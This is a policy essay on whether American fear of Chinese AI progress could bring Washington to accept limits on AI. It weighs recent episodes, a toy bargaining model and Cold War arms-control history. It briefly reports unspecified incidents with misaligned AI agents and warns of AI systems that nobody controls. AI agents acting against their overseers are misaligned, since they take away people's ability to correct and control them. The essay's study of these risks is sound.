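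Outsiders have to infer what officials fear from the policies they choose. Export controls, public funding and lighter regulation are all consistent with a fear of falling behind China. They do little about a model that would be dangerous no matter who controlled it, so restrictions on American developers are better evidence that officials fear the technology itself.

The US reaction to Anthropic's Mythos in spring 2026 is a fairly clean case of safety fear, because the model was American. Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and this led an administration that had promised to leave developers alone to involve itself in their releases. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, who called the result a "de facto involuntary licensing pre-approval regime".

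A Chinese model as capable as Mythos would set off both the competitive fear and the safety fear. IAPS, an American think tank, expects one by February 2027, according to the same article. Some officials would worry that China had caught up, and others that anyone might be able to download the model. If an American company had published the same weights, the competitive fear would mostly go away but the safety fear would remain.

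### Whether the fear follows the benchmarks

People who disagree about what to do often agree on roughly how far ahead the United States is. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, which favours slowing down if safety requires it, puts the best Chinese models six and a half months behind. It also quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, who put the American lead at six to nine months and saw that as a reason to hurry, concluding that "every month counts".

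Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, argued in ChinaTalk in December 2026 that this is a problem of psychology more than of capability. On a trip to Washington, several people told her that tighter controls would put the United States further ahead and so make it more comfortable with slowing down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a version of this argument. When Qian asked how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer, and she thinks that in practice the answer is always "further".

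Qian blames six perceptions of Chinese strength, which she calls the "but China" bundle, that people use as arguments against regulation in the United States. Three concern AI's inputs (talent, electricity and data) and three concern its outputs (commercialisation, the use of open-weight models, and diffusion, meaning how widely people and businesses adopt AI). She thinks people who hold these views mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for capabilities, and single examples for the whole picture.

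The worry about **talent** is that China trains huge numbers of engineers and is luring its stars home, such as Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin. Qian replies that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 still were in 2025. Chinese labs pay about an eighth as much and can't offer as many chips to experiment with. But her figure covers only people who had already moved by 2019, not those who never left China. The Washington Examiner reports that Stanford researchers found the number of AI scholars moving to the United States had fallen by 89 per cent since 2017. Both can be true if American labs keep the people they have and attract fewer new ones. Qian's better argument is that even a real brain drain would be too slow to change who leads during a temporary slowdown.

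The **electricity** argument is that China generates about twice as much power as the United States and is building faster. The Freedom Frequency's *America and China* says China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of capacity since 2020, against roughly 200 in the United States. Qian answers that China has less electricity per person, that industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and that power is no use for AI without chips. The per-person figure is irrelevant, because a data centre needs spare power at one site, not a high national average. The point about chips is much stronger, because although cheap power lets Chinese firms run inefficient processors, as Qian grants, Huawei can't make enough processors of any kind. The Freedom Frequency essay gives more weight to China's power supply, but it also treats computing power as the constraint China has to solve first.

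People who see China as having an advantage in **data** point to its surveillance system and to Beijing's treatment of data as a strategic asset. Qian replies that developers in both countries pretrain their models on largely the same internet content, most of it Western. Chinese makes up only about 1.1 per cent of web content, and platforms such as WeChat block outside crawlers. Progress also depends increasingly on post-training, which needs specialised data that surveillance doesn't supply. She cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that post-training will take 55 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power by late 2026, up from 5 per cent in early 2024. Tencent, which owns WeChat, still has access to the platform's data, but its models are not among those that brought China close to the frontier.

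The perceptions about commercialisation, open-weight use and diffusion rest on the same argument, that the United States is strong at the frontier and China is strong in another area, so a slowdown would take away the one advantage the United States has. Qian objects that many of the things grouped together this way aren't critical to frontier progress, and that claims about them are often misleading.

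That objection is stronger in some areas than in others. China is plainly behind on commercialisation. Its six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. But China does lead in open-weight models. Uren (2026) reports in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* that 60 per cent of the tokens American users requested through OpenRouter in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. About 70 per cent of the derivative models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, build on Chinese ones, according to Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*.

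Diffusion is the hardest of the six to dismiss. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) argues that Washington is racing to the frontier while missing a second race over adoption, in which African developers choose models for reasons such as price and access. If influence comes from use, an official can worry about diffusion without misreading the benchmarks. But diffusion is an odd reason to oppose a slowdown at the frontier. The obvious response to cheap Chinese models is to publish cheap American ones, and a limit on training the most advanced systems needn't prevent that.

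Qian's larger claim is that the anxiety doesn't follow the evidence. If it did, alarm in Washington would rise when the measured gap between American and Chinese models narrowed and fall when it widened. Alarm does seem to rise when the gap narrows, as it did in July 2026, when Kimi K3 scored within 3 points of Claude Fable 5 on a broad index. There is less sign that it falls when the gap widens. American models pulled ahead again in the autumn, yet on 21 November Republicans on two House committees were promoting a new report on the dangers of Chinese open-weight models. That fits Qian's view, but one autumn is weak evidence, and congressional reports take months to write.

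She also overstates her case when she says Epoch AI's index shows China nowhere close to catching up. By the same organisation's figures, the gap narrowed considerably between 2024 and early 2026. A careful official could worry about that trend without believing China has a secret advantage. Her argument also doesn't address fears about safety, since a country six months behind still gets the dangerous capability six months later.

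If Qian is right, that complicates the second premise. American leaders do fear losing, but they would fear it almost regardless of what Chinese firms did, so further Chinese progress would add little to the fear and no American lead would be big enough to remove it.

### What would support the argument for limits

If fear of China can bring Washington to accept limits on AI, a Chinese advance would alarm officials, who would say publicly that the American lead is in danger. Within about six months, the government would propose limits on both countries or accept some at home, and would give Chinese progress as a reason. Talks alone would be weaker evidence.

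The rival view predicts tighter export controls and lighter rules for American developers. Tighter controls alone would be weak evidence for it, because a government might also want them as leverage before negotiating. Looser controls would fit neither view.

Three alarms are recent enough and well enough documented to check: the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, the strong Chinese models of summer 2026, and the Megaspeed affair of November 2026. Three cases can't prove a general rule, and the six months have passed only for the first.

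### The DeepSeek shock

The American reaction to DeepSeek's R1 was a very clear case of competitive fear. R1 rivalled the best American models, and DeepSeek claimed to have spent only $6 million on training. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, and the investor Marc Andreessen called the release AI's Sputnik moment. Turkel recounts in *AI, National Security, and the Global Technology Race* that Trump called it a "wake-up call" and said American industry had to be "laser-focused" on winning.

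The first responses were bans on the chatbot. New York State kept it off government devices, and the Pentagon and Congress took similar steps. In April the administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 to China. In May the House passed a bill that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that supporters of the ban on state regulation warned that the United States would lose the race to China without it. The ban did not become law. The White House titled its July AI plan "Winning the Race". There is no sign that Washington sought limits on AI with Beijing.

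The lighter approach to regulation had begun before the DeepSeek shock, so the evidence above supports the rival view less than it seems to. Trump signed his executive order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI on 23 January, four days before Nvidia's shares collapsed. DeepSeek gave the administration a new argument for a policy it already had. By that summer Trump had agreed to license H20 sales again, which fits neither view.

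### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

A second shock came in the summer of 2026, when Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June and Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, reported that the US lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks", to the surprise of many in Washington. The article appeared in the South China Morning Post, which belongs to Alibaba, one of the companies whose new models Chow credited for the change. Most measurements for mid-2026 put the overall lag at four to eight months, longer than this perceived gap, and British and American government testers found Kimi K3 well behind at hacking.

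In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, staff writer Aqib Zakaria said that everyone in the American AI community was now "a little bit afraid", because they had thought the United States was widening its lead. *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), from the Chinese site Guancha.cn, described the mood in American political and technology circles as close to panic.

Policymakers responded by discussing whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that an employee of a leading Chinese lab feared Congress might make it illegal to download and deploy the models. Such a ban would restrict what Americans could use without limiting what American companies could build.

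The House report takes a similar position, recommending tighter chip controls, action against distillation and support for American open-weight models. Uren likes the last idea but finds the report vague about the risks of using Chinese models. The report warns that ordinary security checks may miss problems, but this is true of models from any country. Its more concrete concern is commercial. The committees fear that the United States will come to depend on Chinese AI, and they call this a deliberate strategy by Beijing. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, and Anysphere, an American company, built a coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

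Trump sounded more confident than afraid. When asked on 13 September whether the industry should slow down or face tighter regulation, he said that the United States was "leading China in AI" and that he wanted to keep it that way. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, relays the exchange from Reuters. Trump used competition with China as a reason against limits even while saying that the United States was ahead.

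Still, this is the only one of the three episodes that was followed by talks. In late September the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on AI. That was a change from the spring, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attacked Senator Bernie Sanders for inviting two Chinese experts to a discussion of AI risk on Capitol Hill. Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard.

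Fear of China, fear about AI safety, or both could have produced the September talks. Supporters of the argument for limits could point out that the talks followed Kimi K3 in July. But safety fears were rising over the same months. Mythos had alarmed officials in April, and a series of incidents with misaligned AI agents came before the autumn debate about slowing down (Parrack, 2026, *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*).

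Washington was toughest on its own AI companies when it felt relatively safe from China, roughly the reverse of what one would expect if fear of China led it to accept limits. Vetting before release and the licence demand on Anthropic both date from between April and early July, before Kimi K3 came out. For much of that time, by Zakaria's account, Americans believed their lead was growing. This is one case, and a scare about hacking drove it, but it is the closest Washington has come to accepting limits.

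### The Megaspeed affair

The alarm of November 2026 was about suspected chip diversion and spying, and had little to do with new models. American authorities had been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had diverted Nvidia chips to China. The New York Times then reported that American intelligence suspected a former Megaspeed chief, Alice Huang, of spying for China, and that she had a personal relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

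None of this is proven. Beijing calls the spying accusation groundless, and Attorney General Todd Blanche has said the Justice Department has not confirmed it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Megablacklisted* (2026). Megaspeed denies diverting chips. It says that inspections by BIS, Malaysian authorities and Nvidia found no evidence of violations and that it may take legal action, according to Hindustan Times' *Scott Bessent blames Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department for delay*.

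The US government responded quickly. On 13 November Bessent complained on television that the Commerce Department had not blacklisted the company. BIS issued its rule on remote access three days later. On 23 November the department added Megaspeed and six linked companies to the Entity List. It will refuse licences to supply them by default, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026).

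Controls thus tightened sharply while Chinese models were probably falling further behind. Leaked chips may worry officials only because they fear what Chinese developers will do with them. But that fear would then depend on news about leaks and spies as much as on the state of Chinese AI, and competitive fear would again have led to controls. None of the officials quoted in these three episodes cited how close China was in AI as a reason to accept limits.

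### Treasury, Commerce and the chip sellers

The Megaspeed affair also exposed a dispute within the administration. Bessent said that the Treasury, State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had for months wanted to list the company, but that "Commerce has the pen". Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) calls this an unusually public rebuke of a fellow cabinet member. It also cites a New York Times report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had resisted tighter limits on selling Nvidia's more advanced chips to China. A person familiar with the BIS investigation denied that Nvidia had intervened in it, and the White House said that Trump had complete confidence in Lutnick.

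Bessent added that Trump had made it very clear that China should get no Nvidia chips better than the A100. That is hard to reconcile with Trump's December 2025 announcement that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which performs arithmetic more than three times as fast. The administration doesn't seem to have settled how far ahead of China it wants the United States to be.

One reason is money. Nvidia wants to sell chips, and the government was to take a quarter of the revenue from H200 sales. Jensen Huang has long argued that selling more chips in China benefits the United States. Nvidia has also signed open letters against restrictions on open-weight models. It has a commercial interest in these models too, because American businesses need hardware to run the Chinese ones. The company kept its access to the president throughout the affair. According to Freedom Bunker, its board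 reinstated Huang on the day of the blacklisting, after Trump had pushed for it.

Some people who want the United States to win also worry that controls could go too far. Writing for the conservative Hudson Institute in 2025, Turkel called for much stricter enforcement but warned that broad restrictions could drive friendly countries to Huawei.

Diplomacy is another reason for restraint. According to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), Reuters reported in June that the administration had held off blacklisting DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. The Commerce Department had added nobody to the list between October 2025 and the Megaspeed decision. The government seems to weigh its fear of losing its lead to companies like DeepSeek against trade, rather than putting that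 fear first, and to act on it when a scandal makes inaction damaging.

Congress has mostly pushed for tighter controls. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, proposed the MEGA Act, which would have restricted Megaspeed immediately and given Commerce 30 days to decide whether to list it. Commerce made most of the bill unnecessary three days after he promoted it. Senator Jim Banks, another Republican, used the affair to press for his AI Overwatch Act, which would control chip exports more closely. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS a firmer legal basis for the rule it has already issued.

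Democrats have also criticised Commerce for acting too slowly. Senator Maria Cantwell accused the department of delaying action on repeated warnings about Megaspeed, and Senator Elizabeth Warren complained in July about the long gap in new listings. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, but this is unlikely to weaken support for the controls. It might strengthen support for regulating American developers, since Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have already called for a moratorium on new data centres. A Congress that was tougher on both China and American AI companies would not fit the argument for limits or the rival view very well.

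### China as a reason not to regulate

Fear of Chinese competition also affects which domestic rules people consider possible. In the podcast episode *Chinese AI*, the host of Cognitive Revolution says that many policy discussions at a Berkeley conference, including some with technical staff at frontier developers, started from the assumption that China would never slow down.

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" because it rests on the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He documents how often governments and companies have made this argument. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that excessive regulation could kill the industry. In its submission to the White House the next month, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Companies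 that want to avoid regulation have an obvious interest in this argument, though that doesn't make it false.

Abiri identifies three promises in the Regulation Sacrifice and rejects each:

- **Speed will produce a lasting lead.** He replies that AI capabilities spread too quickly, and cites a fall in the gap between American and Chinese systems from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months.
- **Deregulation speeds up innovation.** He replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and that environmental standards helped produce Tesla and BYD.
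- **Winning the race makes the country safer.** He replies that an unregulated race spreads tools for cyberattacks and disinformation first, then help with biological weapons, and could end with systems that nobody controls.

The percentages in the first reply are a poor measure of the gap, but its conclusion holds under a better measure, since a lead of four to eight months is not a lasting lead. The second reply is the weakest, because much of the research behind it concerns pollution rules and a limit meant to slow frontier development would slow it by design. It holds for testing and disclosure requirements but not for limits on the pace of development. The third reply is the most important for the argument for limits, because it is meant to turn an official's fear of Chinese competition into fear about safety, on the grounds that racing also puts dangerous tools in Chinese hands.

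Abiri and Qian both reject this reasoning, but from opposite premises. Abiri says the American lead is too fragile to be worth sacrificing safety for, while Qian says it is sturdier than Americans think. Two other essays from late 2026 support Qian's view. Parrack argues that the real American advantage is having about nine times China's computing power, which a slowdown need not give away. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind, instead of six or seven, if they couldn't follow American work so closely, so a slowdown in American labs would slow them somewhat too. It concludes that the United States could regulate AI without necessarily needing a deal with China.

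Together, these arguments make it hard to oppose all regulation because of China. If the US lead is durable, the country can give up some of it for safety, and if it isn't, going faster gains only a few months. Opponents can still defend their position if they believe that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence will gain a decisive advantage. On that view even a one-month lead could decide everything, so neither Qian's benchmarks nor Abiri's account of how quickly capabilities spread would reassure them much.

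## When rivals agree to limits

American officials have responded to Chinese progress in AI mainly with tighter controls and calls to go faster, but that record covers less than two years and one technology. Other rivals have chosen between racing and restraint over battleships, hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles, and some of them accepted limits. Their choices help test the third and fourth premises of the argument for limits: that fear makes American leaders willing to bargain, and that China would agree to terms the United States could accept. Debates on arms control often focus on how to prove compliance, but it makes sense to ask first why adversaries would negotiate at all, as Weisiger (2024) suggests in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*.

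### Why rivals race when both would rather not

A state that arms only to protect itself can still frighten its neighbours. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, and the classic account is *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978). Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also cut Germany off from its trade and colonies. Jervis argued that the dilemma is mildest when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones and when defending is easier than attacking. The first condition is hard to meet with AI, because a model that finds software flaws is equally useful for repairing them and for exploiting them.

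Jervis compares two games in which each player can cooperate or defect. For AI, cooperating means holding back and defecting means racing. In the Stag Hunt, both players like mutual restraint best, and each races only for fear that the other will. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each would most like to race while the other holds back, so even a player who trusts the other is tempted to race. Governments that mainly fear the technology are in something like a Stag Hunt and need reassurance that their rivals will hold back too. Governments that mainly hope to win are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and they also need a way to catch and punish cheats.

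Players who expect to meet repeatedly can cooperate even in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Jervis therefore sees value in splitting a large bargain into a series of small ones, so that each side can check the other at every step and loses little if the other cheats. Splitting the bargain helps much less if the first country to reach artificial general intelligence wins for good, because there would be no next round.

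According to Jervis, the strongest force behind the dilemma is the fear of holding back while the other side doesn't. His example is the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, in which the two camps disagreed about how much harm coming second would do. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters thought that if the Soviet Union got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain."

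Officials can also fail to consider restraint at all. In 1903 a British army memorandum compared what would happen if Britain, Russia or both built railways to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It recommended building and, as Jervis points out, never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, thought that arguments of this kind leave something out. War is costly, so there should be some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting, and it isn't enough to say that each side feels insecure. One has to explain why they can't find the settlement or can't keep to it. He gives two main answers:

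- **Private information.** Each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and each has a reason to exaggerate them to get better terms.
- **Commitment problems.** Both sides would gain from a deal, but at least one of them would later have a reason to break it, and no higher authority can stop it.

Fearon considered a third answer, that some prizes can't be divided, and found it less convincing because states can usually compensate each other in some other way. Powell (2006) later argued that indivisible prizes are really a commitment problem. That matters for AI because people often describe the race as one that only one country can win. The winner could still promise the loser a share of the benefits, but the loser would have no way to hold the winner to that promise.

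### A model of the choice

A small model shows how these ideas bear on the argument for limits. It is only an illustration, and all of its values are invented. Winning the AI race is worth 100 to a country and losing is worth 0, while an equal deal gives each side 50. Racing brings a catastrophe with probability c, which costs each side 100. If there is no catastrophe, the United States wins with probability p. Racing is then worth this much to the United States:

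(1 − c) × 100p − 100c

For China, replace p with 1 − p. Each country accepts a deal if it is worth more than racing.

| Situation | c | p | Racing is worth, to the US | Racing is worth, to China | Who accepts an equal deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US strongly favoured | 0.1 | 0.9 | 71 | −1 | China only |
| US slightly favoured | 0.1 | 0.6 | 44 | 26 | Both |
| China favoured | 0.1 | 0.3 | 17 | 53 | US only |
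| US slightly favoured, then spends 5 on controls | 0.1 | 0.75 | 52.5 | 12.5 | China only |
| US strongly favoured, greater danger | 0.3 | 0.9 | 33 | −23 | Both |

The first two rows show the simplest argument for limits. Washington refuses the deal when its chance of winning is 90 per cent and accepts it at 60 per cent, with nothing else changed. But if Chinese firms keep gaining, Beijing starts to refuse. With c at 0.1, both sides accept only if p is between one-third and two-thirds, so China has to be close enough to worry Washington but not so far ahead that it expects to win.

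The size of that range depends on the danger. If c is 0.2, both accept for any p between one-eighth and seven-eighths. If c is zero, both accept only when the odds are exactly even, and neither gains anything. So in this model competitive fear can't produce a worthwhile deal by itself. There must be some fear about safety, or some other downside of racing that both sides would like to avoid.

The fourth row shows the rival view, that a frightened government can try to improve its odds instead of bargaining. Spending 5 on tighter export controls raises p, the American chance of winning, from 0.6 to 0.75, which makes racing worth 52.5, more than the deal. If the same spending raised p by less than about 12 percentage points, Washington would do better to accept the deal. The argument for limits therefore depends on whether American leaders believe that controls work, as well as on whether they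 are afraid.

In the last row, the United States is as strongly favoured as in the first, but it now accepts an equal deal because the race has become more dangerous. Once c is above one-quarter, both sides prefer that deal whatever the odds. Safety fear is thus a more dependable route to limits than competitive fear, because it lowers the value of racing for both the leader and the follower. Jervis warns, though, that the game turns into Chicken when a breakdown would be the worst outcome for everybody. Each side then tries to convince the other that it won't back down, so a shared fear of disaster can encourage threats as well as agreement.

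An equal split is also only one possible deal, and a leader that refuses it might accept a deal that gives it a larger share. With c at 0.1 and p at 0.9, racing is worth 71 to the United States and −1 to China, so both would do better with a deal worth 75 to the United States and 25 to China. Fearon's argument about war applies here too. Racing is worth 70 to the two sides together, and a deal that avoids the danger is worth 100, so some division must leave both better off.

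Such a deal might not last. Suppose China catches up until the odds are even. Racing is then worth 35 to China, more than the 25 it gets from the deal, so it has a reason to leave. Washington can foresee this and may refuse to sign unless the deal also stops China from catching up. This is a commitment problem, and it arises even if both sides are honest about their current intentions.

Misperception can prevent any deal. If each side believes it has a 75 per cent chance of winning, each values racing at 57.5, so together they would need 115 from a deal that has only 100 to divide. The model also assumes that a deal removes all the danger. If a deal left even a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, perhaps because a third country or a reckless company carried on, an equal share would be worth 42.5, and the United States would rather race if p = 0.6. The model omits domestic politics, the companies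 developing AI and, most importantly, cheating.

### Cheating and inspection

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states spend so much on arms when agreements to limit them would leave both sides richer. They find the usual answer, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a state can prove it is complying by letting inspectors in. But inspectors may also see things that would help the other side win a war.

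In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state decides whether to arm and the other watches. A closed deal relies on what the watching state can learn by itself, from spies or satellites. An open deal adds cooperation, such as inspections. In either case, monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the watching state would rather use the information than keep to the deal. Coe and Vaynman call this tension the transparency–security trade-off.

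The paper shows that without that trade-off, a deal is always possible, however tempting cheating may be. If monitoring detected cheating perfectly and revealed nothing else, cheating would leave both sides where they would have been with no deal, so neither would risk anything by signing.

This example adds both requirements to the invented numbers above, with c at 0.1 and p at 0.6. Suppose a country that cheats undetected has a 90 per cent chance of winning and brings back the 10 per cent danger, so undetected cheating is worth 71. If the other side catches it, the race resumes at the old odds. China would then keep to an equal deal if it had at least a 47 per cent chance of being caught, but the United States would need at least a 78 per cent chance. The leading country is harder to deter because it loses less when the race resumes. An AI agreement might therefore need closer inspection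 of American data centres than of Chinese ones, although the American debate is mostly about Chinese cheating.

Suppose American developers learned enough from inspections of Chinese data centres to raise their chance of winning from 60 to 70 per cent. Racing would then be worth 53 to the United States, more than the deal, so China would have good reason to keep the inspectors out even if it had nothing to hide.

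Coe and Vaynman argue that something like this happened in Iraq. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed inspections of his palaces and of the office that ran his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

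Detection also does little good if nobody acts on it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), in a paper sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to respond to violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If so, the 47 per cent in the example has to be the chance that the United States both catches the cheating and resumes the race. This strengthens the case for agreements with quick, simple responses to violations, but it is a weaker argument against agreements in general, since some have lasted for years.

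### Battleships after the First World War

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is the clearest example of an unequal deal. It limited the total tonnage of battleships and other capital ships in a ratio of 5 for the United States, 5 for Britain and 3 for Japan, with smaller shares for France and Italy. Japan had wanted a ratio closer to 10 to 7 with the United States. American codebreakers removed Fearon's problem of private information by reading Tokyo's telegrams. They learned that Japan would settle for 10 to 6, so the American negotiators held out for that ratio.

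Britain, Japan and the United States agreed to limits mainly to save money. Britain was in debt after the war, the Japanese navy was taking roughly a third of the national budget, and Congress didn't want to pay for the fleet that the American navy had planned. Japan accepted the smaller share because it would probably have fallen further behind in an unrestricted race against American shipyards. The United States and Britain also promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, which made a smaller fleet less risky for Japan.

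Coe and Vaynman explain that the treaty had no inspections because it didn't need them. Battleships were huge, took years to build and were usually built in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them. The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces, since conscripts could quickly become soldiers and airliner factories could switch to making bombers. Checking those limits would have required inspectors, and the British Admiralty feared they would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

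Historians disagree about how much the naval treaties achieved. The powers competed in cruisers instead, which the 1922 treaty limited in size but not in number, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. Critics argue that the treaties left Britain and the United States unready for the war that followed. Coe and Vaynman reply that the powers spent less on large warships for over a decade. Japan's exit looks much like the commitment problem in the 75–25 deal, since Japan accepted a lesser position while it was weak and stopped accepting it when its leaders thought they could do better.

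### The Baruch Plan and the missile gap

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or control all dangerous nuclear work. The authority would inspect every country, and no member of the Security Council could veto punishment for violations. The United States would give up its own bombs only after the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. It tested its own bomb in 1949.

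Americans made the proposal mainly because they feared the weapon itself, since Soviet scientists hadn't yet built one. The Soviet refusal doesn't fit the simple model well, because in that model a country with poor odds should accept almost any deal. Stalin probably expected his odds to improve, and he would have had to open his country to inspectors first and rely on an American promise to disarm later. Historians still argue about whether he refused because of the terms or would have rejected any version, and about how sincere the American offer was.

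For AI, the lesson concerns the fourth premise more than the third. A country that is behind may refuse limits because it hopes to catch up, and it may see the leader's offer as an attempt to make the lead permanent. Beijing could easily see a freeze on computing power that way.

The "missile gap" is the best historical case for the rival view. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, many Americans came to believe the Soviets would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. Some intelligence analysts estimated that they could have hundreds by the early 1960s. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

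There was no such gap. In September 1961, using pictures from the first spy satellites, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets had between 10 and 25 launchers, and the true figure was probably about four. Khrushchev had exaggerated his strength, as Fearon would expect of a weaker party. His boasts led to a larger American arsenal. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and it kept building after officials knew they were ahead.

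In this case, fear of the rival led to a race. The United States had the money and factories to improve its odds, like the government that tightens export controls. Historians differ over how far Kennedy believed in the missile gap and how far the air force inflated it for the sake of its budget. Either way, a mistaken belief about the rival's strength was enough to drive the race. Washington could make the same mistake about AI, since estimates of China's lag vary widely and developers have commercial reasons to exaggerate.

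### The Cuban Missile Crisis and the test ban

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. In June 1963 they agreed to a hotline between Washington and Moscow, and in August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The American Foreign Service Association's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations* describes the crisis as the first impetus to true nuclear arms control, because it shook the leaders on both sides.

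Unlike the hotline, the test ban was a limit. Washington accepted it while it had many more strategic weapons than Moscow, so fear of the weapons themselves explains the decision much better than fear of losing its lead. In the model's terms, the crisis raised the leaders' estimate of c without changing p much, and a confident leader became willing to sign.

The test ban had other causes besides the crisis. Negotiators had been discussing a ban since 1958, and the public was worried about radioactive fallout. Kennedy also hoped that a ban would make it harder for China to get the bomb. His hope fits Cameron's (2020) argument in *What History Can Teach* that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance. He thinks the search for a stable nuclear balance can't explain the negotiations by itself. On this reading, two rivals may agree to limits because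 they both fear somebody else. The United States and China might both fear terrorists or criminals with a powerful open-weight model.

Even after the worst scare of the Cold War, the two sides banned only the tests they could detect from a distance. Underground tests stayed legal because they couldn't agree on inspections. Seismic instruments could not always distinguish a test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. According to an appendix by Coe and Vaynman, the Soviet Union regarded compulsory visits as espionage. Washington eventually asked for seven a year, and Moscow would allow no more than three. Both countries moved their tests underground and kept developing new weapons.

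### SALT I and the end of American superiority

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced two agreements in 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against missiles. An interim agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years, leaving the Soviet Union with about 1,600 on land and the United States with about 1,050.

Nuclear arms control provides the strongest historical support for the argument for limits. The Soviet Union passed the United States in land-based missiles around 1970 and was still building. The American government, worried about Soviet progress, then signed a treaty that restrained both countries. The United States had proposed a similar freeze in 1964, but Moscow rejected it partly because it would have locked in a Soviet disadvantage. Near parity made both sides more willing to accept limits, as the model predicts.

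Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference between 1964 and 1972 to monitoring. The earlier proposal required inspections that neither side really wanted, whereas by 1972 satellites could count launchers. But American spy satellites had been returning pictures since August 1960, well before the first proposal failed, so their arrival can't be the whole explanation. Better satellites no doubt helped, but it's hard to separate their effect from that of parity because the two developed over the same years.

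The United States also had limited means to race. The war in Vietnam was expensive, and in 1969 the Senate came close to stopping the American missile-defence programme. President Nixon had good reason to doubt that Congress would pay to match the Soviet build-up. During the missile gap, by contrast, Washington had responded to a supposed Soviet lead by building more missiles. The comparison suggests that fear of a rival leads to limits mainly when a government also thinks it can't counter the threat by building more weapons at a price it is willing to pay.

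Historians disagree about what Washington wanted from the talks. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes the aims of disarmament, stability and advantage, and argues that the Nixon administration combined all three in the ABM Treaty. The interim agreement also shows signs of the search for advantage. It froze the number of launchers, where the Soviet Union was gaining, but let each side put several warheads on one missile, a technology in which the United States was ahead. The number of warheads then rose steeply. A government may thus accept limits on the part of a race it is losing while speeding up in the part it is winning.

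The United States leads China in its best AI models and its supply of chips, and it can still tighten its export controls. Its position at the end of 2026 is therefore closer to the one it held during the missile gap scare, when it was ahead of the Soviet Union, than to the one it held in 1972, when the two were near parity and signed SALT I.

### Why AI is harder to check than missiles

Cold War satellites could count missile silos because silos were large and stayed in one place. Coe and Vaynman expect monitoring to be harder when a weapon is small, quick to produce, spread over many sites or similar to civilian goods. They say cyber weapons, for example, are much harder to limit than warships. A trained AI model has all of these features. Its weights fit on a few storage drives, and a data centre that trains a forbidden model looks the same from outside as one that serves customers.

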